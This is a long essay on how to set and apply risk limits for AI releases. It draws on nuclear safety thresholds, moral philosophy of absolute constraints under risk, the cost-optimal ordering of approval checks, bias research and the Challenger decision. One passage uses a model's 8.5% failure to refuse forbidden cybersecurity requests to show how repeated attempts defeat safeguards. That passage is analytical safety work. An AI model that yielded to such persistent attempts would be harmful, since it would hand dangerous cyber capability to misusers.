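Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers should have to meet the kind of thresholds that engineers established for nuclear power. They take as their example Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the formal study of risk. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 1 death a year per 10,000 people for nuclear power. Britain later set the same limit for the public. Starr thought technical experts should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk to accept.

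Khlaaf and West also accuse Google DeepMind of reversing the order followed in traditional engineering, where society first decides what risk it will accept and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. They say DeepMind uses the safety case in its Frontier Safety Framework to set the limit. A developer that sets its own limit while arguing that its product is safe can choose one it already meets.

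Safety integrity levels, one of the engineering practices proposed for AI, set limits on how often a protective system may fail when it is needed. The lowest level allows it to fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, engineers need about 300 independent tests without a failure. For 0.01%, they need about 30,000.

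Those sums work if the tests resemble the conditions of real use. A reactor's shutdown system has one job and equipment faults are not deliberate, but people who misuse an AI model look for its weaknesses. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, a rate that would fall within the lowest integrity level. But a person who can try 30 times, with the same independent chance each time, has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can learn little about the risk from the failure rate for a single request without knowing how many people will try, how persistent they are and what they could do with the answer.

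Khlaaf and West would accept part of this, since they hold that nobody can assess a general-purpose model's safety in the abstract and that each use needs its own requirements. Their proposal is therefore better suited to a model with a specific use, such as sorting emergency patients or helping to select military targets, than to the public release of a chatbot with thousands of uses. Their point about who should set the limit does not depend on such calculations. A legislature could decide how much risk to the public is acceptable even if developers cannot yet show that they meet the limit, but it would then have to decide what they may release in the meantime.

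## Whether safety can take absolute priority when every option is risky

A fixed limit on risk, such as the British one for workers, gives everyone a basic protection that no ordinary benefit can override. Philosophers have several accounts of how a moral demand could have that force, but they developed most of them for cases in which people know what their actions will do. Regulators and engineers have to judge chances of harm. A rule that forbids causing a harm doesn't settle what chance of it is too high, and some critics argue that every possible answer is unacceptable.

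### Four kinds of constraint

John Rawls introduced the term "lexical priority" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match. Rawls similarly ranked basic liberties above economic gains, so a society may not give up a liberty to make its members richer. A regulator who gave safety this kind of priority over benefit would always choose the safest option and use benefits only to break ties. This rule is stricter than a gate, which requires only a minimum level of safety, because the regulator would have to choose a useless plant over a very useful one that was slightly less safe.

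In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick uses the term "side constraint" for a limit on what a person may do, as opposed to a goal to promote. Someone whose goal is to have fewer poisoned rivers might poison one to stop two other people from poisoning one each, but a side constraint against poisoning rivers would forbid this. This idea supports a gate on each actor's own conduct that the actor cannot pass by pointing to worse harms prevented elsewhere. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) treats Nozick as an absolutist but notes that he nearly retracts his absolutism in one footnote.

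Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A doctor at the end of a long shift might follow the hospital's dosage limit even though she thinks a patient needs more, because she knows she is too tired to trust her judgment. A safety gate of this kind requires officials to leave benefits out of the decision. Lee-Stronach (2018) points out in *Morality Under Risk* that this involves no claim about whether the protected consideration outweighs the excluded ones, so an official can believe that a project's benefits are enormous and still have a reason not to act on them.

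In threshold deontology, a constraint holds against ordinary benefits but gives way when enough is at stake. One version forbids killing an innocent person to save five people but allows it to save a million. Because a large enough benefit can override the constraint, it is not strictly a gate, but it may work like one in practice if no ordinary project comes near the threshold.

Whether safety can take absolute priority also depends on which benefits it is supposed to override. Philosophers usually discuss a choice between saving one life and curing a mild headache for each of a very large number of people. Many think we should save the life, whatever the number. Lazar suggests in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that each headache sufferer would have a duty to put up with the headache if that saved the life, so none of them has a claim to relief instead, and there are no claims to add up.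 But nobody has a duty to lose their legs to save a stranger, so the claims of people who would lose their legs do count, and enough of them can outweigh the life. A safety gate based on this reasoning would exclude convenience and small savings from the weighing, but not lives saved, so a gate that no benefit can override needs a stronger premise.

### Three rules for a chance of harm

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist might allow this if he means to kill them and forbid it if he doesn't realise what he is doing, but nobody can tell which is true. With Lee-Stronach's account of the rules they consider, the argument runs as follows:

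1. An absolutist theory forbids every act of a certain kind, such as killing an innocent person, whatever good the act would do.
2. People are seldom certain whether an act is of that kind, so the theory needs a rule for acts that might be.
3. The rule could forbid an act if there is any chance at all that it is of that kind, only if this is certain, or if the chance is above some limit.
4. A rule against any chance forbids nearly everything, because nearly every act has some chance of killing an innocent person.
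5. A rule that requires certainty allows nearly everything, because nearly nothing is certain.
6. A rule with a limit can require each of two acts and yet forbid doing both.
7. So absolutist theories cannot give adequate guidance about risk.

The sixth step is the least obvious. Suppose a doctor must not take more than a 15% chance of harming a patient, and treating each of her two patients carries an independent 10% chance of harm. She ought to treat each of them. But the chance of harming at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so she ought not to treat both. The third step is open to challenge, because Smith and Jackson did not examine every rule that an absolutist might accept. Lee-Stronach therefore calls their conclusion a conjecture.

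Huemer tries to close that gap and to extend the argument to any view on which one consideration always defeats another, however much of the other there is. He thinks that if everything except the probability is held fixed, only the same three answers are available. If breaking a promise were always wrong, the rule against any chance would forbid every act, because any act might break a promise the person has forgotten. The rule that requires certainty makes the priority pointless. Huemer argues against a limit using a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The principle is that if it is acceptable to do A whether or not you do B, and acceptable to do B whether or not you do A, then it is acceptable to do both.

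The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like a bomb that you can disarm by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but that explodes if you cut both. Cutting the red wire is not acceptable if you also cut the blue one, so this case is not a counterexample to Huemer's principle. The doctor's treatments do not interfere with each other in this way. Someone who keeps the limit must therefore either reject the principle or explain why the treatments are not really independent.

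Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Courts that required certainty could never convict anyone, but under any lower standard, a country that holds enough trials is almost sure to punish some innocent people, and its officials know this in advance.

### Ten releases

Suppose a company may release an AI model only if the chance that the release causes a catastrophe is no more than 1 in 10,000. It has ten models for different uses, and the chance for each is 0.9 in 10,000, so each release meets the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one release causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.00009)¹⁰, which is about 9 in 10,000.

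| Number of releases | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Judged one at a time | Judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 in 10,000 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 1.8 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 9 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 861 in 10,000 | Pass | Fail |

The total risk depends on whether the individual risks are independent. If a single hidden flaw would make all ten models fail or none of them, the combined chance is still 0.9 in 10,000. But some accumulation of risk is hard to avoid. Lazar observes that if enough people take small risks with others' lives for trivial benefits for long enough, somebody will eventually die for those benefits.

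The limit does not define what counts as one release, so a company can get around it by splitting a release into stages. A single release with a risk of 9 in 10,000 fails. If the company instead offers the same model to ten groups of customers in turn, with a separate risk of 0.9 in 10,000 each time, every stage passes, although the total risk is almost the same.

We can also split up the outcomes of a single act. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) examines the proposal that people may ignore risks below some tiny level. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists several philosophers who have used this idea to help absolutists deal with risk. Suppose the level is 1 in 5 million, and you hand a friend a pill from a pile of 10 million. Ten of the pills are deadly and the rest cure headaches. The chance of handing over a deadly pill is 1 in a million, which is too high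 to ignore, but the chance of handing over any particular deadly pill is only 1 in 10 million. If we list the ten deadly pills as ten separate outcomes, we may ignore every one of them. If we list all 10 million pills separately, every outcome falls below the level, including the harmless ones, and there is nothing left to base a decision on.

Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If someone spends an hour unprotected in a ward full of contagious patients, infection in any given second is very unlikely, but it would need no special explanation. Splitting the hour into seconds therefore doesn't make the risk one that people may ignore. For the same reason, the company can't pass the gate by dividing up a release. But on Smith's measure, the occurrence of at least one of ten abnormal outcomes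 is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. If a catastrophe from each release would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would at least one catastrophe across 1,000 releases, even though the chance of that is 8.6%.

A limit also means that a tiny change in risk can reverse the decision. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and one of the models would save 1,000 lives through better medical care. The company may release the model if the risk is 0.99 in 10,000, which is 0.99 expected deaths. If the risk is 1.01 in 10,000, or 1.01 expected deaths, the company may not release it even if it would save a million lives. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within 2 in a million. Weighing benefits against harms also has a point where the decision changes, but the two are about equal there, so a small error in the estimate makes little difference. At a gate's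 limit, the benefits may be a thousand times the expected harm, and the same error can mean losing nearly all of them.

### When no option meets the limit

So far the company could always meet the limit by releasing nothing, but a doctor may have no option that meets a similar limit. Suppose a disease kills every untreated patient and two medicines cure it. One has a 20% chance of causing a fatal reaction and the other a 1% chance. If the doctor may not accept more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a patient's death, both medicines exceed the limit, and so does leaving the patient untreated.

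The four kinds of constraint handle this case differently. A strict lexical ranking still gives an answer, the 1% medicine, because that option has the lowest risk. A side constraint against killing patients applies only to what the doctor does, so she can always satisfy it by withholding treatment. The patient then dies, unless he releases her from the constraint by consenting to the risk. In threshold deontology, the constraint might give way because a life is at stake. If the constraint is an exclusionary reason, someone must have decided beforehand whether it covers cases where doing nothing is fatal.

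Treating a death as infinitely bad would make the two medicines and no treatment equally bad, because any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. The doctor would then be allowed to choose any of them. Lee-Stronach and Martin Smith avoid this by giving each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for lesser harms, and comparing lesser harms only when the scores for deaths are tied. The 1% medicine then scores −0.01 for deaths and the other −0.2, so the doctor should use the safer one. But under this rule, no amount of headache relief could justify a short drive to buy a friend painkillers, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone. Lee-Stronach and Smith therefore need a level below which people may ignore a risk, which brings back the problem of the pills.

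Some absolutists have proposed, in effect, a gate followed by a weighing. In Patrick Hawley's version, one first eliminates every act whose chance of violating a prohibition is above a limit, then chooses the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach objects with a case of 30 patients who all need one of two drugs. The better drug has a 90% chance of suiting each patient, and the limit on the chance of harming anyone is a lenient 95%. The chance that the better drug suits all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so giving it to everyone carries a 96% chance of harming somebody and is ruled out. Giving everyone the other drug is riskier still, and a second prohibition, against giving a patient the drug more likely to harm them, rules out a mixture. The rule therefore eliminates every option, even though the better drug is the right choice for each patient.

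Lee-Stronach concludes that the problem affects only theories that forbid acts regardless of the alternatives. He proves that no such theory can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that some acts are wrong even though they are not certain to violate a prohibition. A theory can avoid the problem if what it forbids depends on the other options, as with a rule against taking more risk than necessary. This solution is open to many moral theories but not to a fixed limit, because a release at 1.01 in 10,000 exceeds the limit whatever else the company could have done.

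### A priority with finite values

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected values to defend the view that saving a life comes before curing any number of mild headaches. In their approach, each further headache adds less badness than the one before. Martin Smith gives a simple version in which one headache counts as −1, two as −1½, three as −1¾ and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death that counts as −2 is worse than any number of headaches without being infinitely bad.

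Because all the values are finite, a small risk to life doesn't automatically outweigh every lesser concern. Lee-Stronach imagines a donor choosing between two charities. One hands out mosquito nets, but most are defective, so a donation has only a 1% chance of saving a life. The other reliably cures thousands of headaches. If a life is worth 10 and curing the headaches is worth about 5, the nets have an expected value of 0.1, so the donor should give to the headache charity. If the nets were certain to save a life, the donor should choose them however many headaches the other charity could cure.

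This approach also yields a limit on risk that nobody has to stipulate. If H is the harm of a catastrophe and L is the upper limit on total ordinary benefits, no ordinary benefit can justify a risk above L/H. With H at 10,000 and L at 1, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The benefit needed rises smoothly with the risk, so there is no sudden jump at the limit. A risk of 0.5 in 10,000 requires a benefit above 0.5, and a risk of 0.99 in 10,000 requires one above 0.99.

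The ten releases are still a problem because the verdict depends on whether they are judged singly or together. Suppose each release, judged alone, has a benefit of 0.95 and an expected harm of 0.9, so it passes. Judged together, the ten have an expected harm of 9 and a total benefit of at most 1, so they fail. Lee-Stronach finds the same difficulty when the donor receives a second $1,000. If the headaches already cured count, the money should go to the nets, because curing more headaches is worth almost nothing. Otherwise, the donor should cure more headaches. He says the defence he and Lazar offered works only if somebody can explain, on principle, whether to judge single acts or whole sequences. His thesis sketches an explanation, based on Alex Voorhoeve's theory about which people's claims we may add together.

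Martin Smith objects that this approach values people's wellbeing unequally, since the millionth person's headache counts for far less than the first person's but hurts just as much. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, reject infinite values for lives but argue that capping the value of lesser goods also causes many problems. A cap is least plausible when the benefits include lives, because the thousandth person saved by a new medicine matters as much as the first. This approach therefore cannot support a gate against projects that save many lives.

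### Limits for a person and for a programme

Another reply gives each person a right not to face more than a certain risk. The doctor with two patients may then treat both, because neither faces more than a 10% chance of harm and the pair has no separate right. British limits on individual risk have a similar form. But if one patient needs three drugs for three conditions, the risks add up for that patient and the conflict returns. The same happens with the ten releases if each threatens the whole public, because everybody faces all ten risks.

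A limit on the risk to each person can also lead to terrible decisions when many people are in danger. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A 10% limit forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of being killed. Britain's separate figure for accidents that could kill 50 people or more partly addresses this problem.

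The most direct reply is to apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 to all ten releases together. They would then pass only if each carried a risk of at most about 0.1 in 10,000, a ninth of the actual figure. Lee-Stronach suggests that this may suit some dangers better than others, because when a risk threatens everyone alike, as a nuclear disaster does, an official may care only about the chance that it happens at all, not about which plant causes it.

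This makes the verdict on a release depend on what else has happened. The first model, at 0.9 in 10,000, uses up nine-tenths of the allowance, so a second, equally safe model fails only because it came second. Huemer raises a similar problem about courts. Even if they convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person over millions of trials is far above the limit. If each jury must count other juries' convictions, the standard of proof has to rise with every trial. If each jury counts only its own, a jury that convicted someone else last month may need to be 99% sure of guilt, while another needs to be only 95% sure.

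A regulator can limit risk by giving each company a yearly allowance, but the boundaries between companies and between years are then set for convenience. A company that uses up its allowance in December can wait until January, and two separate companies get two allowances where a merged company would get one. A yearly allowance of 1 in 10,000 also adds up to about a 1% risk over a century. That may be acceptable, but the regulator has to defend both figures.

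### A large but finite weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If a certain violation of a constraint has a finite weight W, then a probability p of violating it has a weight of p × W. Suppose causing a catastrophe has a weight of 1,000,000. A release with a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing one then needs a benefit of more than 90, and ten such releases need more than 900 in total. If each has a benefit of 100, they pass whether the regulator judges them singly or together, and if each has a benefit of 80, they fail either way. The benefit needed also rises gradually with the risk, from 99 at 0.99 in 10,000 to 101 at 1.01 in 10,000.

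This fits threshold deontology well, because W is the point at which the constraint can be overridden even when the violation is certain. Smith and Jackson argued in later work that threshold deontology also faces the problem of risk. That seems right for versions that keep a separate limit on probability, but versions that multiply, as Huemer proposes, avoid the problem.

The drawback is that the constraint is no longer a gate, because a large enough benefit can override it. A benefit of more than 1,000,000 would justify a certain catastrophe, and a benefit of 1,000 would justify a risk of 9 in 10,000. Still, a heavy weight protects people much better than an even-handed comparison does. Keating (2019) complains that critics of his work on risk assume a choice between absolutism and economic efficiency. The British test of gross disproportion falls between the two, since it can make a safeguard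 compulsory even if the safeguard costs several times what it saves.

### The limit as a policy

Someone who accepts Huemer's finite weights can still want officials to apply a fixed limit. Lee-Stronach distinguishes a rule that defines which acts are right from a procedure for finding them, such as a checklist. The procedure only has to be reliable, accurate and efficient. Driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but that doesn't refute a speed limit of 50. An official can likewise agree that a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 is barely worse than 0.99 and still refuse the release, because a firm limit gives better results over many cases than judging each one afresh.

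Understood this way, the limit no longer conflicts with Huemer's principle, because it isn't a claim about which acts are acceptable. A regulator can allow a risk of 0.9 in 10,000 for each release and 3 in 10,000 for all of a company's releases in a year. A company may then release three models at the first limit in a year, but not a fourth. The regulator can choose both numbers on practical grounds and change them if they work badly.

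Raz's concept of exclusionary reasons explains how an official can reasonably refuse a release that seems worth the risk. If she does better overall by following a risk limit than by acting on her own estimates, she has a reason not to act on those estimates, even when they are right. Lee-Stronach points out that philosophers have hardly examined how such reasons work under uncertainty, such as whether they weaken as the probability of harm falls. A written policy can settle this by stating the probability of harm at which officials must stop considering benefits.

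A fixed limit on risk will sometimes make officials turn down a project that is worth its risk. If they can set the limit aside whenever they feel sure a project is worth it, they are back to weighing costs and benefits. If the limit is binding, its supporters need evidence that the good refusals it produces outweigh the bad ones, which depends on how well officials would judge risks and benefits without it. Supporters also can't claim that no benefit could ever justify a greater risk, since they would have chosen a higher limit if they had expected it to work better.

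## How the order of checks affects cost, bias and accountability

Officials who do not give any one value absolute priority still have practical reasons to care about the order of their checks. A good order saves staff time. It can also keep a promised benefit from influencing how officials judge a risk, and help outsiders notice when somebody has ignored a warning. These aims sometimes favour different orders, and checking safety first does not always save time.

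### The cheapest order

Suppose a project must pass several tests and the office stops at the first failure. Let c be the cost of a test and q the probability that it rejects a project, and assume the test results are independent. For two consecutive tests, running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, because the office runs test 2 only on projects that pass test 1. Running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Test 1 should therefore go first if q₂c₁ < q₁c₂, or equivalently c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.

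The cheapest order runs the tests in rising order of c/q, where c is the cost of testing one project and q is the chance that the test rejects it. This ratio is the average cost of rejecting one project with that test. Swapping two adjacent tests doesn't affect the cost of any later test, because the same projects pass both either way. So if the test with the higher ratio comes first, swapping the two saves money. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the rule to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who found it independently in different fields.

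Consider an office with three tests, with costs in hours of staff time:

| Test | Cost (c) | Chance of rejection (q) | c/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design check | 2 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Benefit-harm assessment | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Full safety evaluation | 50 | 20% | 250 |

In this order, the expected cost is 2 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 50 = 47.5 hours per project. The other orders cost more:

| Order | Expected cost |
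|---|---|
| Design, benefit-harm, safety | 47.5 |
| Design, safety, benefit-harm | 48.2 |
| Benefit-harm, design, safety | 53.3 |
| Safety, design, benefit-harm | 62.8 |
| Benefit-harm, safety, design | 66.4 |
| Safety, benefit-harm, design | 67.4 |

The rule puts the design check first, as the precondition argument does, but it puts the safety evaluation last. The fastest order therefore does not always put safety gates first. Here, though, moving the safety evaluation ahead of the benefit-harm assessment adds only 0.7 hours, or about 1.5%, so time is little reason to object to it. Leaving the design check until later adds more.

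*Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (2026) warns against the simpler rules of always starting with the cheapest check or with the one that rejects the most. In this example, starting with the checks that reject the most gives the second-best order. Starting with the cheapest would fail if the office added a one-hour check that rejects only 1% of projects. Its ratio would be 100, so it would belong after the two-hour design check.

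The office also has to know how many hours each check takes and what share of projects it rejects. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015), a paper on database searches, describes the ordering problem as solved only when such values are exact. The safety evaluation would move up to second place if it rejected more than 25% of projects or took less than 40 hours, and a new office could easily misjudge either figure by that much. The design check's position is much more secure, since it would lose first place only if it took more than 60 hours or rejected fewer than 1% of projects.

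An office can often do part of a safety evaluation early. Suppose a three-hour screen catches half of the unsafe projects, for example by checking whether a laboratory has the containment equipment its experiment needs. The screen rejects 10% of projects, so its ratio is 30 and it goes second. The full evaluation stays last and still takes 50 hours. The expected total falls to about 45 hours, less than for any order of the original three tests.

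### Tests that depend on each other

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but a team that designs a study badly may also exaggerate its benefits. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 projects would fail the benefit-harm assessment, and that 86 of those also have flawed designs. The design check rejects 300 projects, including these 86, so the benefit-harm assessment rejects only 14 of the remaining 700, or 2%. Its ratio is now 20/0.02, or 1,000, while the safety evaluation's is still 250. The safety evaluation should therefore go second, which reduces the expected time per project from 50.3 hours to 48.2.

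When tests are correlated, their order should reflect how many projects each test rejects among those that passed the earlier ones. *Opportunistic Content Search of Smartphone Photos* (2011) applies this idea in a photo search program that keeps updating its estimates and reordering its checks. This rule of thumb does not guarantee the cheapest order. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the cheapest order for correlated tests is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A fast method can, however, find an order that costs at most four times the minimum. An office with three tests can compare all six orders.

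Some orders may be impossible. If the benefit-harm assessment uses the safety evaluation's estimate of harm, it must come second, and the best available order requires 48.2 hours. Pathogen research had the same constraint, because the estimate of harm depended on the check of the laboratory.

The rule also treats a failed project as finished, although applicants often revise and try again. Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, in *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, extend it to factory goods that workers can repair after a failed inspection. In an approval office, a repair can make an earlier check out of date. If the safety evaluation leads a hospital to restrict a triage tool to adults, someone has to redo the earlier benefit-harm assessment, because it covered the unrestricted tool. An office that expects many such repairs has a reason to run the safety evaluation earlier than it would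 under the rule.

### How news of benefits changes judgements of risk

The calculation assumes that each test's rejection rate is fixed, but people may apply the tests more or less strictly depending on their order. A promised benefit is not evidence that a project is safe, but people often treat it as such.

In surveys, the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. Yet one would expect actual risk and benefit to rise together across the products a society keeps, because people tend to ban dangerous products with no benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both ratings from a general feeling about the technology. They called this the affect heuristic and tested it in two experiments.

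In the first study, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Half the students had about five seconds per item, to make careful analysis harder. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but only borderline significant.

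The second experiment is more directly relevant to the order of checks. More than 200 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one kind of text, describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The text on the high benefits of nuclear power, for example, discussed oil imports and growing demand for electricity but did not mention accidents. A student who judged risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change the risk rating after reading it.

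Many students also changed the rating that their text did not address. Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75. After reading that nuclear power was low in risk, students lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. But the texts changed the rating they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the 657 attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved opposite to the prediction 23% of the time.

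In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their plans. The table shows the average change in the rating that each text did not address.

| People read that | Rating that might change | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
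| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The main finding held up, except that news of low benefits did not raise the risk ratings. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found the same inverse relation for many other hazards, although Efendic and colleagues cite a 2019 study that did not find it. The cause of the relation is less certain. Neither version of the experiment showed that feelings produce it, and Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

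These results support having approval committees judge risk before they hear about benefits. But that order also has a problem, because news about risk changed the benefit ratings more than news about benefits changed the risk ratings. A committee that has just learned that a project passed its safety check may overrate the project's benefits. Reversing the order would only move the bias to the risk judgement. It would be better for separate groups to make the two judgements without seeing each other's material.

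The results apply only partly to committees. The participants were students and members of the public who gave quick opinions about whole technologies and had nothing at stake. Committee members read long files, argue with each other and may have to explain their decisions. The experiments also gave each person only one kind of information, so they do not show that reading order would change the verdict of a committee that reads everything. An average shift of 0.62 points would mostly matter for borderline projects. But a committee with a crowded agenda also works under time pressure, and its members usually know a project's expected benefits before they open the safety file.

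### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

Forensic scientists have studied a similar problem in experienced professionals. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which researchers gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had judged before, this time adding that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, although the prints were the same. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* quotes a review that found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, showing that expectations influence examiners' conclusions.

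Laboratories can keep irrelevant facts, such as a confession, from the examiner by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what the examiner needs. But some information is both necessary and biasing. An examiner must eventually see the suspect's print to compare it with the smudged one from the crime scene, and may then find matching details in the smudge that are not there.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking for this situation:

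1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features.
2. The examiner also records how confident they are about each one.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print.
4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits.

An earlier version allowed any revision as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. They propose limits, including a cap on the number of changes and a rule that examiners may add features but not delete them. Examiners could revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but revising a confident one might require a second examiner who has not seen the suspect's print.

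In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of official findings about circular reasoning in that case.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model that William Thompson built to test whether context makes examiners' decisions more accurate, as some practitioners argue. They reason that if most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who knows about the confession will be right more often. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker evidence as a match, which can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. The confession is also counted twice if it helps to produce a fingerprint match, because the jury will hear about it anyway and will wrongly treat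 the match as separate evidence.

The same reasoning applies to an approval committee, which should count a project's benefit once, when it weighs the project. If the benefit has already made the committee more lenient about the design, it is counted twice. For example, Gutfreund worries that a large promised benefit in animal research can influence how much harm a committee considers necessary.

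A committee could borrow the procedure by asking a methods reviewer to grade the design and record a level of confidence before reading the section on benefits. If the reviewer later changed a confident grade, the change would go to a second reviewer who had not read that section. The procedure suits gates better than weighing, since nobody can weigh benefits without knowing them. It works less well here than with fingerprints, because a reviewer can guess a cancer trial's intended benefits from its title. Reviewers may also need to know the aim to decide whether the design is adequate.

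Experts also disagree about which material is the least biasing. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about sexual abuse. Nineteen would start with the transcript of the police interview, then watch the recording and finally read the suspect's statement. Another 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most objective evidence, while others feared that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

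Recording an early judgement can itself create bias. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through a case. Those who first leaned towards innocence tended to acquit at the end, and those who first leaned towards guilt were more likely to convict. Holding to a first judgement is useful if it rested on the right evidence, because the rest of the file is then less likely to sway the reviewer, but it does harm if the reviewer was hasty. An office that adopts the procedure should therefore give the first reviewer enough time and let new evidence about the design change the grade. None of these studies tested an approval committee, so the case for using the procedure there depends on a fairly close analogy.

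### What outsiders can see

If a hospital requires validation but installs a triage tool that nobody has validated, a journalist or a patient's lawyer needs only the rule and the missing study to see that something went wrong. A hospital that only weighs costs and benefits is harder to catch. In the earlier example, the unvalidated tool was the better choice only if its chance of working was above about 69%. An official who thinks the chance is 50% but wants the tool can write down 70%, and the calculation will favour the tool. Outsiders may suspect that 70% is too generous, but they would have trouble proving that the estimate was dishonest.

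The advantage of a gate over a cost-benefit weighing depends on the kind of gate. Anyone can check whether a required study exists, but a condition such as "adequate safeguards" leaves nearly as much room for argument as a weighing. A numerical limit on risk falls in between, because outsiders can compare the estimate with the limit but may not be able to check the estimate itself. Outsiders need access to the record in every case.

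Officials can resist pressure to relax a standard more easily if they set it before they know which project it will stop. Once a project has a launch date, a budget and a waiting customer, anyone who proposes a stricter standard appears to be attacking that project. Setting the standard in advance also settles who has to prove what. If it requires evidence that a part works in the cold, a part without that evidence fails the check. Without such a standard, the people who are worried may have to prove that the part will break.

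### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony and documents to reconstruct the decision to launch.

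The evening before the launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber O-rings would seal too slowly. In a teleconference with NASA, the company recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another challenged the reasoning behind it.

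Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and according to one of them, nobody in the room spoke in favour of it. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". After about half an hour, Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund later testified that the usual roles had switched. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready, but that night its engineers tried to prove that they would fail, and had only evidence of a serious risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, remarked that it was impossible to prove that every seal would fail, because five of them held even on that flight.

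A written limit would have put the burden of proof back on the people who wanted to launch. Gene Thomas, the launch director, did not know about the engineers' objections. He told the commission that 53°F should have been in the launch criteria, the document that controlled most launch decisions, and that with this information "we wouldn't have launched". This was easy to say after the accident, but it is plausible because he would only have had to compare the temperature with the limit, not settle a dispute about rubber. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. A limit set months earlier would have been harder to reverse in half an hour.

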